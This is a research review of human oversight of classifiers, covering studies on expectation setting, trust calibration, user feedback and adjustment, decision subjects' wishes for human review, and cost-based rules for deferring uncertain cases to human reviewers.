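If errors disappoint people who expected too much, telling them beforehand what to expect should help. Kocielnik and colleagues tested three ways of doing this with an email assistant that highlights requests for a meeting. People expected about 75% accuracy, so the researchers set the assistant's true accuracy at 50% to make sure it would disappoint them. The first method, an accuracy indicator, showed a half-filled gauge and the figure 50%. The second, an explanation, listed example sentences with the assistant's decision on each. The third, a slider, let people choose between more detections, with more false alarms, and fewer detections, with more missed requests.

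In a first study, with 116 people after exclusions, each technique had its intended effect. People who saw the accuracy indicator expected 68% accuracy on average, while the others expected 79%. The indicator corrected expectations only partly, since 68% is still 18 points above the figure it showed. The explanation increased people's sense of understanding, and the slider increased their sense of control.

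The second study tested whether preparation helps once people use the assistant. Participants handled 20 emails with one of two versions, each of which got ten wrong. One made eight false alarms and missed two requests, while the other made two false alarms and missed eight requests. Afterwards, participants rated how useful the assistant was and whether they would use it, and Kocielnik and colleagues averaged these ratings into a seven-point measure of acceptance. For the version that missed more requests, acceptance was 5.23 among people who had received one of the techniques and 4.56 among those who had received none. For the version with more false alarms, the techniques made no significant difference.

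Kocielnik and colleagues argue that preparation helps only if the system would otherwise fall short of expectations, and that people found the version with false alarms about as good as they had expected. This fits the expectation confirmation model, but the evidence is weak. The groups without preparation had only 23 and 21 people, and the preparation techniques had no significant effect when both versions were combined. The techniques also didn't change how accurately or quickly people handled the emails.

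Human oversight should aim for trust that follows a classifier's performance, rather than for acceptance in itself, because a reviewer who readily accepts a poor classifier may check it less. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, studied this with 418 people in the UK. Each participant saw 15 images of skin lesions, with a melanoma score from a classifier, a score for how reliable the prediction was, and a map of the image areas that influenced it. Beforehand, one group saw no example predictions, a second saw confident examples, a third saw unconfident examples, and a fourth saw one of each. A fifth group also saw one of each, and learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could change the model's prediction a lot.

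Participants rated their trust in each prediction from 0 to 100, and Ventura and colleagues measured how far these ratings were from the model's actual performance. Only the disclosure of limitations reliably affected this distance, and the group that received it differed from the group without examples on just three of six performance measures. Ventura and colleagues call the differences inconsistent and consider their hypothesis, that disclosure would produce the best match between trust and performance, only partly confirmed. The study doesn't establish that disclosure improves this match. Trust in single predictions was higher after disclosure (73) than in the group without examples (67), although one might expect a warning to lower it.

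The particular set of 15 cases explained an average of 31% of the variation in the distance between trust and performance, compared with 3% for what people had seen beforehand. Ventura and colleagues take this as a sign that participants noticed how good the predictions were. However, part of the effect may be arithmetic. If people give ratings near 70 whatever they see, their trust will match the model's performance on a set where it is 70% accurate and be too high on a set where it is 50% accurate. The sets explained only 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves, which suggests that participants noticed the differences only slightly.

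The match between trust and performance also did not improve over the 15 cases. Participants never learned the true diagnoses, so they had little chance to recognise errors and adjust their expectations. The same is true of much real work with classifiers, where people learn the correct answer late or not at all.

### Which mistakes count most against a classifier

People can judge two equally accurate classifiers very differently. In the email study, both versions were right half the time, but people estimated the accuracy of the one with eight false alarms at 71% and the one with eight missed requests at 58%. Kocielnik and colleagues had predicted the opposite, in line with a common belief among designers that false alarms annoy users more. They attribute the result to the work each error causes. A user can ignore a wrongly highlighted sentence, but has to find a missed request and enter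 the meeting by hand. They do not expect the same result in every application. With film recommendations, for example, users can easily see a bad suggestion but do not notice a good film that the system failed to suggest.

How obvious a mistake is also affects people's confidence in a classifier. In an experiment reported in *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues, 2023), participants read 30 sentences from product descriptions, each labelled as describing a laptop or a jacket. They said whether they agreed with each label and afterwards estimated how many had been correct. Three invented classifiers, each judged by 45 people, all got eight labels wrong (73% accuracy), but on different kinds of sentence.

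| Sentences with the wrong labels | Estimated accuracy | Labels participants agreed with |
|---|---|---|
| Easy (mentions a hood, for example) | 66% | 64% |
| Difficult | 73% | 79% |
| Impossible (could be either product) | 78% | 86% |

Much of this difference seems to come from whether people noticed the errors. When unsure, many went along with the label. Participants whose classifier erred on the impossible sentences accepted 67% of its labels for those sentences, although eight of the ten were wrong. For the classifier that erred on easy sentences, people's estimates of its accuracy were almost the same as the share of its labels they agreed with, so there is no sign that obvious errors lowered the estimates for any reason other than being noticed.

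The result might be different if people knew the classifier was a machine. Papenmeier and colleagues did not tell participants who or what had assigned the labels, and showed no confidence scores. Participants in the studies by Dietvorst and colleagues rated the model as better than people at avoiding obvious mistakes, so an obvious mistake by a machine would violate that expectation. Most errors in the cat-and-dog experiment were obvious, since people can usually recognise either animal at a glance. On ambiguous cases, where errors are harder to spot, a reviewer who judges a classifier by the errors they notice will instead overestimate its accuracy.

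## What people want from human involvement, and how having it changes their view

Suppose a bank's classifier marks a reliable customer as likely to default. The loan officer who notices the mistake may want to change that one answer, teach the model to do better next time, have someone supervise it, or have people make these decisions instead. The customer may want a hearing from somebody who can reverse the refusal. Both could say that the system needs human input, and the code that Meyers and colleagues used does not separate most of these wishes.

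People want different things from human involvement, and these call for different designs. Teaching the model affects only later cases, and an appeal usually comes after the decision. Machine learning researchers often call teaching the model "human-in-the-loop" as well. People also express most of these wishes without having seen the model fail, so a request for human input after an error is weak evidence that the error caused the request.

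### Changing a single answer

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey had previously shown that people turn away from a model once they have seen it err. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, they tested whether people would accept an imperfect model if they could change its forecasts. In Study 1, 288 people in a university laboratory forecast the percentile ranks of 20 high school students on a mathematics test. They learned beforehand that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. One group had to choose between using only the model's forecasts and using only their own. Two other groups had the same choice, but people who chose the model could change its forecasts. One of these groups could change all 20 forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, and the other could change any 10 by any amount. A fourth group saw the model's forecasts and could use them as they liked.

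Study 2 repeated this with 1,040 people online, who ranked US states by number of airline passengers. Study 3, with 816 people, returned to the students and varied the size of the permitted adjustment. The table shows the share of each group that chose the model.

| Permitted changes to the model's forecasts | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 47% | 47% |
| Any 10 of the 20, by any amount | 73% | 77% | – |
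| All, by up to 10 percentiles | 76% | – | 71% |
| All, by up to 5 percentiles (ranks in Study 2) | – | 75% | 71% |
| All, by up to 2 percentiles | – | – | 68% |

Letting people adjust the model's forecasts raised the share who chose to use it by at least 20 percentage points every time, and how much they could adjust them hardly mattered. In Study 3, people who could move a forecast by up to 10 percentiles moved it by only 5 on average, and those who could move it by up to 2 moved it by 1.3. They seem to have minded being stuck with the model's forecasts more than they wanted to make their own. In Study 1, 68% relied on their own forecasts when the alternative was a model they couldn't change, but only 24% did so when they could adjust each of its forecasts slightly.

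Participants made this choice before they had seen the model make a wrong forecast, so they didn't need to experience a failure to want some control. But they knew its average error, and none of the studies offered an error-free model for comparison.

The accuracy results are less encouraging for human review. In Studies 1 and 3, the groups that could change the model's forecasts had smaller errors than the group that couldn't, but this was because more of them used the model. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that participants often made the model's forecasts worse. In Study 2, people who could rewrite ten forecasts did no better than those who could change none, although far more of them had chosen the model. Some of them made large changes, and those who rejected the model made unusually inaccurate forecasts.

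Rewriting a limited number of forecasts is also the closest match to overriding a classifier. A reviewer can move a forecast by two percentiles but can only keep or replace a label such as "cat", so the small adjustments that worked best in these studies have no direct equivalent for labels. Large changes may still help if the reviewer has information that the model lacks. Dietvorst and colleagues cite research on supply chains in which experts' large adjustments reduced forecasting error, while their small ones brought no benefit.

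Study 4 tested how control affects people's opinion of a model after they have used it. For ten forecasts, 818 people either used the model's forecasts unchanged, could adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, or could change them as much as they liked. Those who couldn't change anything were less satisfied with the process even before they learned how accurate the forecasts had been. Once they learned the average error, they were the only group to become significantly less satisfied and less confident, although their forecasts were slightly more accurate than the others'. Everyone then chose a method for ten more forecasts. Having had control apparently made some people more willing to give it up, since 30% of those who had been able to make changes chose to use the model unchanged, compared with 12% of those who hadn't.

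However, the groups differed in more than control. People who had to use the model unchanged only looked at its forecasts, while the others had to make forecasts themselves. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that this experience may have taught them how difficult forecasting is. That could have made them more forgiving of the model even if their changes had been ignored.

This tolerance means an organisation could win acceptance for a model by letting people make token adjustments, without anyone catching more of its errors. Still, in the second round, people who could adjust the model's output by up to 10 percentiles made smaller errors than people who could use the model freely.

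### Teaching the model

People who discover a flaw in a classifier may want to fix it, especially if they can see what caused it. Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues tested this in *No Explainability without Accountability* (2020), in two experiments with 180 people each. Participants imagined sorting their boss's email and looked at 20 messages that a classifier had labelled as about hockey or baseball. The classifier mislabelled five messages in one experiment and two in the other. Half the participants saw the three words that had most influenced each label. Some participants could correct the labels, some could name three words that the model should use, and the rest could give no feedback.

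Afterwards, participants rated how important it would be to be able to give feedback to improve the model. The average was 6.4 out of 7 for the poor classifier and 6.3 for the good one, and neither the explanations nor the opportunity to give feedback made a significant difference. The experiments therefore provide no evidence that seeing a model's flaws makes people more eager to fix it, but they can't rule this out, because averages so close to the top of the scale left little room for an increase. Agreeing that feedback is important also takes no effort, and Smith-Renner and colleagues point out that the ratings don't measure how often people would give it.

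With the poor classifier, people who saw explanations were more frustrated and trusted it less, while those who could give feedback were less frustrated and trusted it more. Smith-Renner and colleagues had expected explanations to frustrate people by showing them flaws they couldn't fix. If so, explanations should have caused frustration mainly when people couldn't give feedback, but their effect didn't differ significantly depending on whether people could. In their written answers, participants mostly blamed the classifier's poor quality. With the good classifier, average frustration was lower (2.6 out of 7, compared with 3.9), and neither explanations nor feedback changed it significantly.

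Many people expected the model to improve even if nobody taught it. Of the 60 people who could not give the poor classifier feedback, 53% predicted that it would correctly label an email it had just mislabeled. This doesn't have to contradict Reich and colleagues, because someone can believe that algorithms learn from mistakes but that people learn better. Only 13% of the 60 explained that the model had nothing to learn from. The rest may be disappointed again if nobody retrains the classifier.

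After the experiments, Smith-Renner and colleagues applied each participant's feedback to the model. Corrected labels raised the poor classifier's accuracy from 76.5% to an average of 83.6%, and suggested words raised it to 86.2%. The good classifier's accuracy rose only from 94.4% to 95.1% with corrected labels and 95.8% with suggested words. The poor classifier had learned from 16 emails, so its training data more than doubled when another 20 were added. An organisation whose classifier has already learned from many thousands of cases should expect much less improvement from a single user's corrections.

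### How correcting errors affects trust

People who correct a classifier may come to think less of it. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) showed 153 people 90 images in three rounds. A simulated system had drawn boxes around human faces and made mistakes in 18 of the images. Everyone judged whether the system had got each image right. One group also deleted wrong boxes and drew missing ones, and the researchers told this group that the system would learn from the corrections between rounds. But the researchers had fixed the results in advance, so that accuracy rose from 70% to 90%, fell from 90% to 70%, or stayed at 80%.

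The people who corrected the boxes gave lower estimates of the system's accuracy and trusted it less, whether the system got better or worse. Honeycutt and colleagues had expected corrections to increase trust if the system then improved. They suggest that spending extra time on errors made the errors easier to remember, or that people found the work a nuisance. The experiment couldn't separate the effect of correcting from the effect of believing that the system was learning, because the same group did both.

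A follow-up, *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026), separately varied the feedback people gave and whether they believed the system was learning in Experiment 1. Some people only marked images as right or wrong, while others also corrected the boxes. Within each group, some believed the system was learning and others didn't. Accuracy stayed at 80% throughout.

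Experiments 2 and 3 used a text classifier, also 80% accurate, that labelled textbook passages as history or computer science and listed the five words that most influenced each label. One group gave no feedback, another corrected the labels and rated the words, and a third also rewrote the list of words. People can reasonably disagree about which five words matter most, whereas a label is either right or wrong. Honeycutt and colleagues expected people to see rewriting the list as bringing the model closer to their own thinking, so that doing it would not lower their opinion of the model.

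| Experiment | Material | People | Effect of more detailed feedback on trust | Effect on estimated accuracy | Estimates over the rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Faces | 153 | Lower | Lower | Actual accuracy varied |
| 2026, Experiment 1 | Faces | 107 | Not significant | Not significant | Fell |
| 2026, Experiment 2 | Text | 144 | Not significant | Not significant | Rose |
| 2026, Experiment 3 | Text | 94 | Not significant | Not significant | Rose |

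The abstract of the 2026 paper states that feedback on objective errors lowered both trust and perceived accuracy. That was the 2020 result, but Experiment 1 did not confirm it. Experiment 1 found no significant effect on trust, and Honeycutt and colleagues treat the p-value of .050 for estimated accuracy as not significant. The only significant difference, which barely passed the threshold, was that people who corrected the boxes thought the system had changed more for the worse over the three rounds. Whether people believed the system was learning made no significant difference, but this comparison was weak because those who were supposed to believe it agreed only mildly that the system used their feedback (4.7 out of 7).

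Experiment 1 also isn't an independent check on the 2020 study, because two of its four groups were the original participants. Honeycutt and colleagues recruited new people only for the other two.

The evidence for a contrast between objective and subjective feedback is therefore weaker than the paper's title suggests. Detailed feedback had no significant effect on trust or estimated accuracy in any of the 2026 experiments, whether people corrected boxes or chose words. The clearest difference was that accuracy estimates fell over time for faces and rose for text, although the true accuracy never changed. Feedback can't explain this difference, because the estimates changed this way in all groups, including people who gave no feedback on the text classifier. The experiments also differed in material, number of cases and whether people saw reasons for the labels. It is plausible that subjective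 feedback harms trust less, but testing this would require both kinds of feedback on the same task.

Working with the model doesn't necessarily make people better at judging its answers. In *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look* (Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues, 2024), 18 people, most of them graduate students in machine learning, made 1,400 decisions on whether to accept a classifier's identification of a bird. In some sessions they saw a fixed explanation. In others they could also choose which parts of the photograph the classifier should use, and then see its new answer. They decided correctly 73.6% of the time with this control and 72.7% without it, which is not a significant difference. Guessing would have given 50%.

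People struggled to reject wrong answers, doing so only about 60% of the time whether or not they could control where the classifier looked. When they redirected it and its wrong answer didn't change, they rejected that answer in 53% of cases, compared with 65% when it switched to the correct bird. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that an unchanged answer makes people more confident in it. Testing a classifier by steering it may therefore make a reviewer more likely to trust a wrong answer. The birds were also mostly large and centred in the photographs, so redirecting the classifier often had little benefit.

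### Supervising the classifier or replacing it

Many people want humans to supervise AI regardless of how a particular model has performed. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* found that fewer than one in ten US adults surveyed would let AI make the final decision on hiring, loans, college admission, parole or medical priority without human supervision. Yet 72% had used at least one major AI tool, so the reluctance isn't confined to people who avoid the technology. Because the survey asked about decisions where a mistake could cost someone a job or their freedom, the results are weak evidence of how much supervision people would want for a model that classifies photographs of cats and dogs.

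It is harder to establish whether failures strengthen this wish. In the email experiment with the poor classifier, 11% of participants explained their frustration rating by saying that someone would have to review the model's decisions. These comments are close to the remarks that Meyers and colleagues counted, and again nobody had asked about supervision. Smith-Renner and colleagues don't report the corresponding figure for the good classifier. Their other figures imply that it was at most 13%, so it may have been lower, the same or slightly higher.

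The preference for human decision-makers over machines varies across studies. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) note in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* that most earlier comparisons found that people consider human decision-makers fairer than fully automated ones. Even without a model failure, people may think that a human is easier to persuade or will consider things that numbers leave out. However, *Perceptions of Fairness and Trustworthiness Based on Explanations* describes an experiment in which 200 people read about a high-stakes decision by a human or an automated system, with identical, thorough explanations, and rated the automated system as fairer. People may therefore prefer humans partly because they assume a person would explain the decision better.

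The forecasting studies also suggest that when people can choose only between a fixed model and a person, some who choose the person might be content with a model they could adjust.

### What decision subjects want

Decision subjects usually can't adjust the system themselves, and they depend on someone else to use whatever control there is. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues studied this with a system that a city might use to detect illegal holiday rentals. They interviewed 21 people who rent out their homes to holidaymakers, then showed 223 online participants a scenario in which the city used either a fully automated system or a human working with an algorithm. The scenarios also varied in whether the model followed fixed rules or estimated probabilities, and in whether its data were public.

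People rated the combination of human and algorithm as more able and more benevolent than the automated system. Further analysis suggested that they also saw it as having more integrity, meaning that it would stick to sound principles. The type of model and the source of the data had no clear effect on their own. People who gave higher ratings for ability and integrity also gave higher ratings for fairness, and the ability and integrity ratings statistically accounted for the effect of adding a human on perceived fairness. This fits the idea that people find a process fairer when a human is involved because they expect the human to be competent and principled. But Yurrita and colleagues did not vary competence or integrity directly, so people who already found the process fair may have rated the decision-maker higher on everything. They also did not test decisions made by a human alone.

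Earlier experiments gave mixed results. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) report that being able to contest a decision made people see the procedure as fairer, while human oversight had no detectable effect. The human in that experiment checked only cases where the algorithm had low confidence, but another study in which a human supervised every decision also found no significant difference. Applicants may care more about being heard than about whether someone supervises the system. Comments from the 2023 participants also revealed tensions between human involvement and a quick decision, and between considering personal circumstances and treating everyone alike.

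People also want help contesting a decision, beyond a form to fill in. *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* draws on 21 interviews about the same kind of rental case, possibly with the same people. The interviewees wanted to work with someone to make sense of the decision, to have support in challenging it, and to know clearly who is responsible. A human who only confirms the classifier's label does not meet any of these needs.

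In a Johns Hopkins University survey of 2,122 US adults, more than 73% wanted a legal right to deal with a real person in areas such as medicine, court and schools, according to The Independent's *Hate talking to AI customer support?* (2026). In the nationally representative survey presented in Consumer Reports' *Majority of Americans are Uncomfortable with AI in Employment, Housing, Healthcare Decisions*, 91% of respondents wanted a way to correct the data that an algorithm had used, according to EFF, a US digital rights organisation.

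These figures are high partly because the questions offer a benefit without mentioning a drawback, such as a longer wait for a decision. The requests also differ. Someone can talk to a person who has no power to change the outcome, and correcting a wrong income figure may not require a human to judge the case.

None of these surveys shows that model failures make people want to appeal. People may appeal a correct decision because they dislike it, and they have no reason to appeal a mistake in their favour, so the number of appeals is a poor measure of how often a classifier is wrong. It is also a poor measure of how many people want human review, because some don't know they can ask for it. PPC Land's *Most Dutch people do not know their rights* (2026) reports a study for the Dutch Data Protection Authority in which nearly two in five respondents were unaware of their right to human intervention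 in important automated decisions.

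## Deciding which cases go to a person

Appeals cover only decisions that someone knows about and wants to dispute. To catch other errors before they take effect, an organisation has to choose cases for review in advance, often using only the classifier's confidence score. Deferral means handing a case from the classifier to a person under a stated rule, such as a confidence score below a cut-off. Participants in the cat-and-dog experiment could look at every picture, including those with green borders, but under this kind of rule nobody reviews the answers above the cut-off, so even an excellent reviewer can't correct the errors among them.

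### Weighing an error against a review

The basic rule goes back to Chow (1957), who wanted to find the best possible system for recognising characters. Chow gave weights to errors, rejections and correct readings, and looked for the system with the lowest expected cost. Such a system should reject a case when answering it would cost more, on average, than rejecting it. If a person takes over the rejected cases and sometimes gets them wrong, the rule becomes

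defer if (1 − p) × C > R + h × C,

where p is the classifier's confidence, C the cost of an error, R the cost of a review, and h the probability that the person is wrong.

Suppose an error costs 10, a review costs 1, and the person is wrong 5% of the time. The right-hand side is 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.5, so the classifier should defer when 1 − p is above 0.15, or when its confidence is below 85%. Letting the answer stand costs 2 on average at 80% confidence and 1 at 90%, compared with 1.5 for deferring. If the person were wrong 20% of the time, the cut-off would drop to 70%.

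Gupta, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Take Expert Advice Judiciously*, count the person's errors in the total cost but not in the rule for deferring to a person. With the costs above, that rule has a cut-off of 90%, so cases between 85% and 90% go to a person even though the review costs more than it saves.

The harm from an error and the effort of a review are often hard to measure in the same unit, as with a missed tumour and ten minutes of a radiologist's time. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) examines two goals that don't require this comparison. An organisation can set a maximum error rate for the cases the classifier decides and defer as few as possible, or it can fix the share of cases the classifier decides and minimise the error rate among them. Franc and colleagues prove that both goals lead to the same kind of rule as Chow's,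 which ranks cases by the expected loss from the classifier's answer and defers those above a cut-off. To build such a rule, a developer needs a score that ranks the cases correctly, even if it is inaccurate as a probability.

### Automatic yes, review, automatic no

With two categories, such as "yes" and "no", a single score, q, can represent the probability of "yes". Confidence in "no" is then 1 − q, so the 85% cut-off becomes two thresholds. The classifier answers "no" if q is below 15% and "yes" if it is above 85%, and a person decides the cases in between. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) writes Chow's rule in this form and points out that the exact probability doesn't matter once it is past a threshold. An inflated score therefore does no harm if it is on the same side of each threshold as the true probability.

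The thresholds need not be symmetric. Suppose that missing a "yes" costs 20, a false "yes" costs 5, and a review costs 1 and is always right. If q is the probability of a "yes", an automatic "no" is cheaper than a review only when q is below 5% (20 × q < 1), and an automatic "yes" is cheaper only when q is above 80% (5 × (1 − q) < 1). Fraud departments may similarly approve payments with low fraud scores, send ambiguous ones to an analyst and block those with high scores, as Deng (2026) describes in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*. Deng's method sets separate limits for the share of fraud among approved payments and the share of legitimate payments among blocked ones.

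If scores are calibrated and reviewers are perfect, an organisation with a fixed number of reviews will get the most answers right by starting with the cases whose scores are closest to 50%. Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, show that under these conditions, reviewing a case with score q prevents an average of q or 1 − q errors, whichever is smaller. Reviewing a case with a score of 50% prevents half an error on average, while reviewing one at 95% prevents a twentieth. As the organisation moves away from 50%, each review prevents fewer errors on average than the one before.

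Muric and Minton also applied their method to a system that decides whether two records describe the same thing. They report an F1 score above 0.985 with less than 3% of the pairs going to review. (F1 combines the share of "yes" answers that are correct with the share of true "yes" cases that the system finds; 1 is perfect.) However, they didn't have the correct answers for these pairs, so they calculated the result from the system's own scores, assuming that these were calibrated. An overconfident classifier would look even better in this calculation, because extreme scores imply few errors. Muric and Minton recommend checking calibration before choosing thresholds.

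### What calibration changes in 1,000 cases

In an invented example, two classifiers each sort 1,000 cases into two categories and get 200 wrong. Both send every case with less than 85% confidence to a reviewer, who finds 70% of the errors among those cases and never changes a correct answer.

| | Calibrated | Uncalibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Cases sent to review | 400 | 50 |
| Errors among them | 180 | 20 |
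| Errors the reviewer corrects | 126 | 14 |
| Errors left | 74 | 186 |
| Error rate among unreviewed answers | 3.3% | 18.9% |
| Total cost (10 per error, 1 per review) | 1,140 | 1,910 |

Review hardly helps the uncalibrated classifier because it makes 180 of its 200 errors with high confidence, so they never reach the reviewer. Even a perfect reviewer would leave those 180 uncorrected, compared with 20 for the calibrated classifier. Sending the right cases to review would therefore achieve much more than training the reviewer.

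But the calibrated classifier also needs eight times as many reviews, which explains part of its advantage. Suppose the organisation with the uncalibrated classifier added 350 reviews of randomly chosen cases, so that it also did 400. The added reviews would include about 66 errors, and reviewers would correct 46 of them, leaving about 140. The number of reviews therefore accounts for about 46 of the 112 errors that separate the two classifiers in the table. The other 66 or so are due to better selection of cases for review.

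Gupta and colleagues compared deferral before and after temperature scaling, using a network that sorted small photographs into ten categories with 88.9% accuracy. The human labels were 95% accurate, and an error was treated as ten times as bad as a review. With its original confidence scores, the network deferred 877 images, and accuracy rose to 94.4%. After temperature scaling lowered its confidence, it deferred 1,595 images, and accuracy rose to 95.9%.

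Gupta and colleagues don't give the number of images behind these figures, but their final comparisons use 5,000. If these figures also come from 5,000 images, the first 877 reviews prevented about 275 errors, or one for every three reviews. The 718 additional reviews prevented only about 75, or one for every ten. At the chosen costs, calibration therefore made the answers more accurate but barely reduced the total cost.

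### Why calibration is not enough

Even a calibrated score doesn't help choose cases if it is the same for all of them. If each of the 1,000 cases had a score of 80%, a cut-off of 85% would send every one to a reviewer. A reviewer with time for only 400 would have to pick them at random and would see about 80 errors instead of 180.

Less extreme versions of this problem are harder to notice. *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) gives the example of a model that predicts a 50% chance of heads, which may be because the coin is fair or because the model cannot distinguish between two coins with opposite biases. Similarly, 100 answers with a score of 90% might consist of 50 that are certain to be right and 50 that each have an 80% chance of being right. The score is correct on average, but an 85% cut-off lets all 100 through, including the 50 that should go to a person. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel,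 Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) found such hidden differences in modern networks for images and text, particularly on data unlike the training data.

Gupta and colleagues saw something similar in their network, which was still poorly calibrated on pictures of cars after they calibrated it on the whole dataset. They then grouped similar images and calibrated each group separately. This made little difference at the costs above (95.75% accuracy with 1,563 deferrals), though they report improvements at other costs.

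Many calibration methods also leave the order of the cases unchanged. Suppose a classifier scores four answers at 99%, 97%, 95% and 90%, and recalibration lowers these to 88%, 82%, 75% and 65%. If answers below 85% go to review, recalibration raises the number reviewed from none to three. But a reviewer who always takes the two least certain cases still gets the same two. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, make the general point that if recalibration preserves the order and the classifier keeps the same share of cases, it keeps the same cases, with the same errors among them.

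If the uncalibrated classifier in the 1,000-case example were the calibrated one with inflated scores, its 400 lowest-scoring cases would contain the same 180 errors. The organisation could find them by reviewing those 400 cases, without recalibrating the classifier. But it couldn't tell from the scores that 400 reviews were worth doing.

Temperature scaling does not always preserve the order of cases by confidence if there are more than two categories. Suppose one case has logits of 2, 0 and −10, giving a confidence score of 88%, and another has logits of 3, 0 and 0, giving 91%. With T = 2, these scores drop to 73% and 69%. The second case is now less certain because it has two plausible alternatives to the leading category, and both gain probability. Rabanser and Papernot note that such changes in order can improve the selection slightly. Methods that put scores into a few bins can make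 it worse, because all cases in a bin get the same score and the choice among them becomes random.

Rabanser and Papernot measure how well a score selects cases by comparing it with a perfect order, in which every correct answer ranks above every wrong one. In the 1,000-case example, a perfect order would put all 200 errors in the first 200 reviews. They tested three networks on photographs in a hundred categories. Temperature scaling made the scores much better calibrated but barely improved the order. Averaging the predictions of five separately trained networks improved the order most, because their predictions differ on some images that a single network would confidently get wrong. No method can make the order perfect, because some cases are ambiguous even to the best possible classifier.

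If the probabilities contain errors, one cut-off for all categories may no longer be the best choice. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* proposes a separate cut-off for each category and reports better results than Chow's rule on images of the ground taken from above. Separate cut-offs could help a classifier that is overconfident about cars but not about ships.

### Predicting where the person does better

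The formula at the start of this section uses the same human error rate for every case. In learning to defer, a second model, called the rejector, predicts how likely the person is to get a particular case right, and the case goes to the person only if that probability is higher than the classifier's own. Suppose the classifier is 70% confident about each of two photographs. A person would be right 60% of the time on the first, which is very blurred, and 98% of the time on the second, which shows an animal half hidden behind a sofa. The formula treats the two alike, but learning to defer sends only the second to the person.

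The rejector usually has to learn from cases that people labelled, which makes the method expensive. Gupta and colleagues compared two such systems with their own simpler approach, in which the classifier defers when its confidence falls below a cut-off and the final answer combines its probabilities with the person's label. They simulated an expert who was always right on six categories of photograph and guessed on the others. One learning-to-defer system raised accuracy from 94.3% for its classifier alone to 97.3%, with 2,320 deferrals. The simpler approach raised it from 93.5% to 98.66%, with 1,916 deferrals. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the classifiers differed and only the simpler approach combined the two answers. Still, it gives no reason to assume that a trained rejector will beat a well-chosen cut-off.

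Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) prove in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* that a calibrated rejector makes the best possible choices if and only if it distinguishes the cases that the person should handle from all the others. It doesn't need to know the person's exact chance of being right on each case. But if it can't tell blurred photographs from half-hidden animals, it will predict that the person has a 79% chance of being right on either kind and defer them all. The team is then right 79% of the time, compared with 84% if only the half-hidden animals go to the person.

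The more specific the person's expertise, the finer the distinctions the rejector has to make. In the extreme case, the rejector would contain so much information about the person's judgement that the person might no longer be needed.

Deciding when to defer is harder when the person knows something the system can't observe. Suppose a classifier is 80% confident about each scan. A doctor would be right 95% of the time for patients they have treated before and 55% of the time for other patients. If the doctor has treated half the patients, but the system has no record of which, it can only use the doctor's average of 75%. It therefore never defers, and 80% of the answers are right. If it knew which patients the doctor had treated, it could defer those cases and 87.5% of the answers would be right. Better calibration on the available data would not recover the lost 7.5 points. Nalisnick and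 colleagues suggest collecting the missing information only for cases near the boundary between deferring and not deferring, where it is most likely to change the decision.

They consider it more natural to combine the classifier's answer with the person's when the person has much information of their own. One method multiplies the classifier's probability for each category by how often the person gives their chosen label to cases in that category. Suppose the classifier gives cat 60% and dog 40%, and the person says "dog", as they do for 90% of dogs and 10% of cats. The products are 0.06 for cat and 0.36 for dog, so the combined probability of a dog is 0.36/0.42, or about 86%. This method needs a human answer for every case it is used on, so it saves no work by itself. Gupta and colleagues used it only on deferred images, and accuracy rose from 95.75% to 96% without any further deferrals.

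The multiplication assumes that, within each category, the person's answer and the classifier's are independent. If both labels are "cat" because of the same pointed ear, the method counts the ear twice and becomes too confident. Nalisnick and colleagues tested this with 28,997 human labels for photographs, combining them with a network's predictions while varying the network's calibration. Combined accuracy was highest when the network's expected calibration error was 0.22, which is poor, and was lower for several better-calibrated versions. In a second test, a network classified images of skin lesions, and a simulated person knew only the patient's age and sex and the lesion's location. The best-calibrated network gave the best combined results in that test.

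A well-calibrated classifier can therefore be less useful to someone who relies on the same evidence. This applies to combining answers by this formula. The results on deferral are mainly mathematical proofs, and they assume that both the person and the classifier are calibrated, which is hard to check in practice.

### When reviewers have limited time

A fixed cut-off lets the workload vary. If 400 of today's 1,000 cases fall below 85% confidence but the reviewers can handle only 250, the organisation has to lower the cut-off, postpone cases or hire more people. If the number of reviews is fixed instead, the cut-off varies from day to day. On a day with many difficult cases, an answer with 60% confidence may take effect without review, while on an easy day a reviewer checks answers at 95%.

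*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) limits the number of cases each reviewer receives per batch, such as a working day's cases. A monthly limit would allow a reviewer to sit idle for weeks and then receive more cases in one day than they could handle.

Capacity also affects who should get which case. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) points out that if one fraud analyst is better than the rest at everything, standard learning to defer sends that analyst every case. For example, two analysts might each have time for 100 cases, with 100 easy and 100 hard ones to review. The better analyst gets 95% of the easy cases and 85% of the hard ones right, and the other gets 93% and 60%. Together they get 178 cases right if the better analyst takes the hard ones, but only 155 if the better analyst takes the easy ones.

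### Checking the confident answers

Any of these rules can stop working when the data change. Rabanser and Papernot tested classifiers on increasingly distorted photographs, and on cancer images from a different hospital system than the training data. As the images became less like the training data, low confidence became a less reliable sign of error, and the classifiers became confidently wrong.

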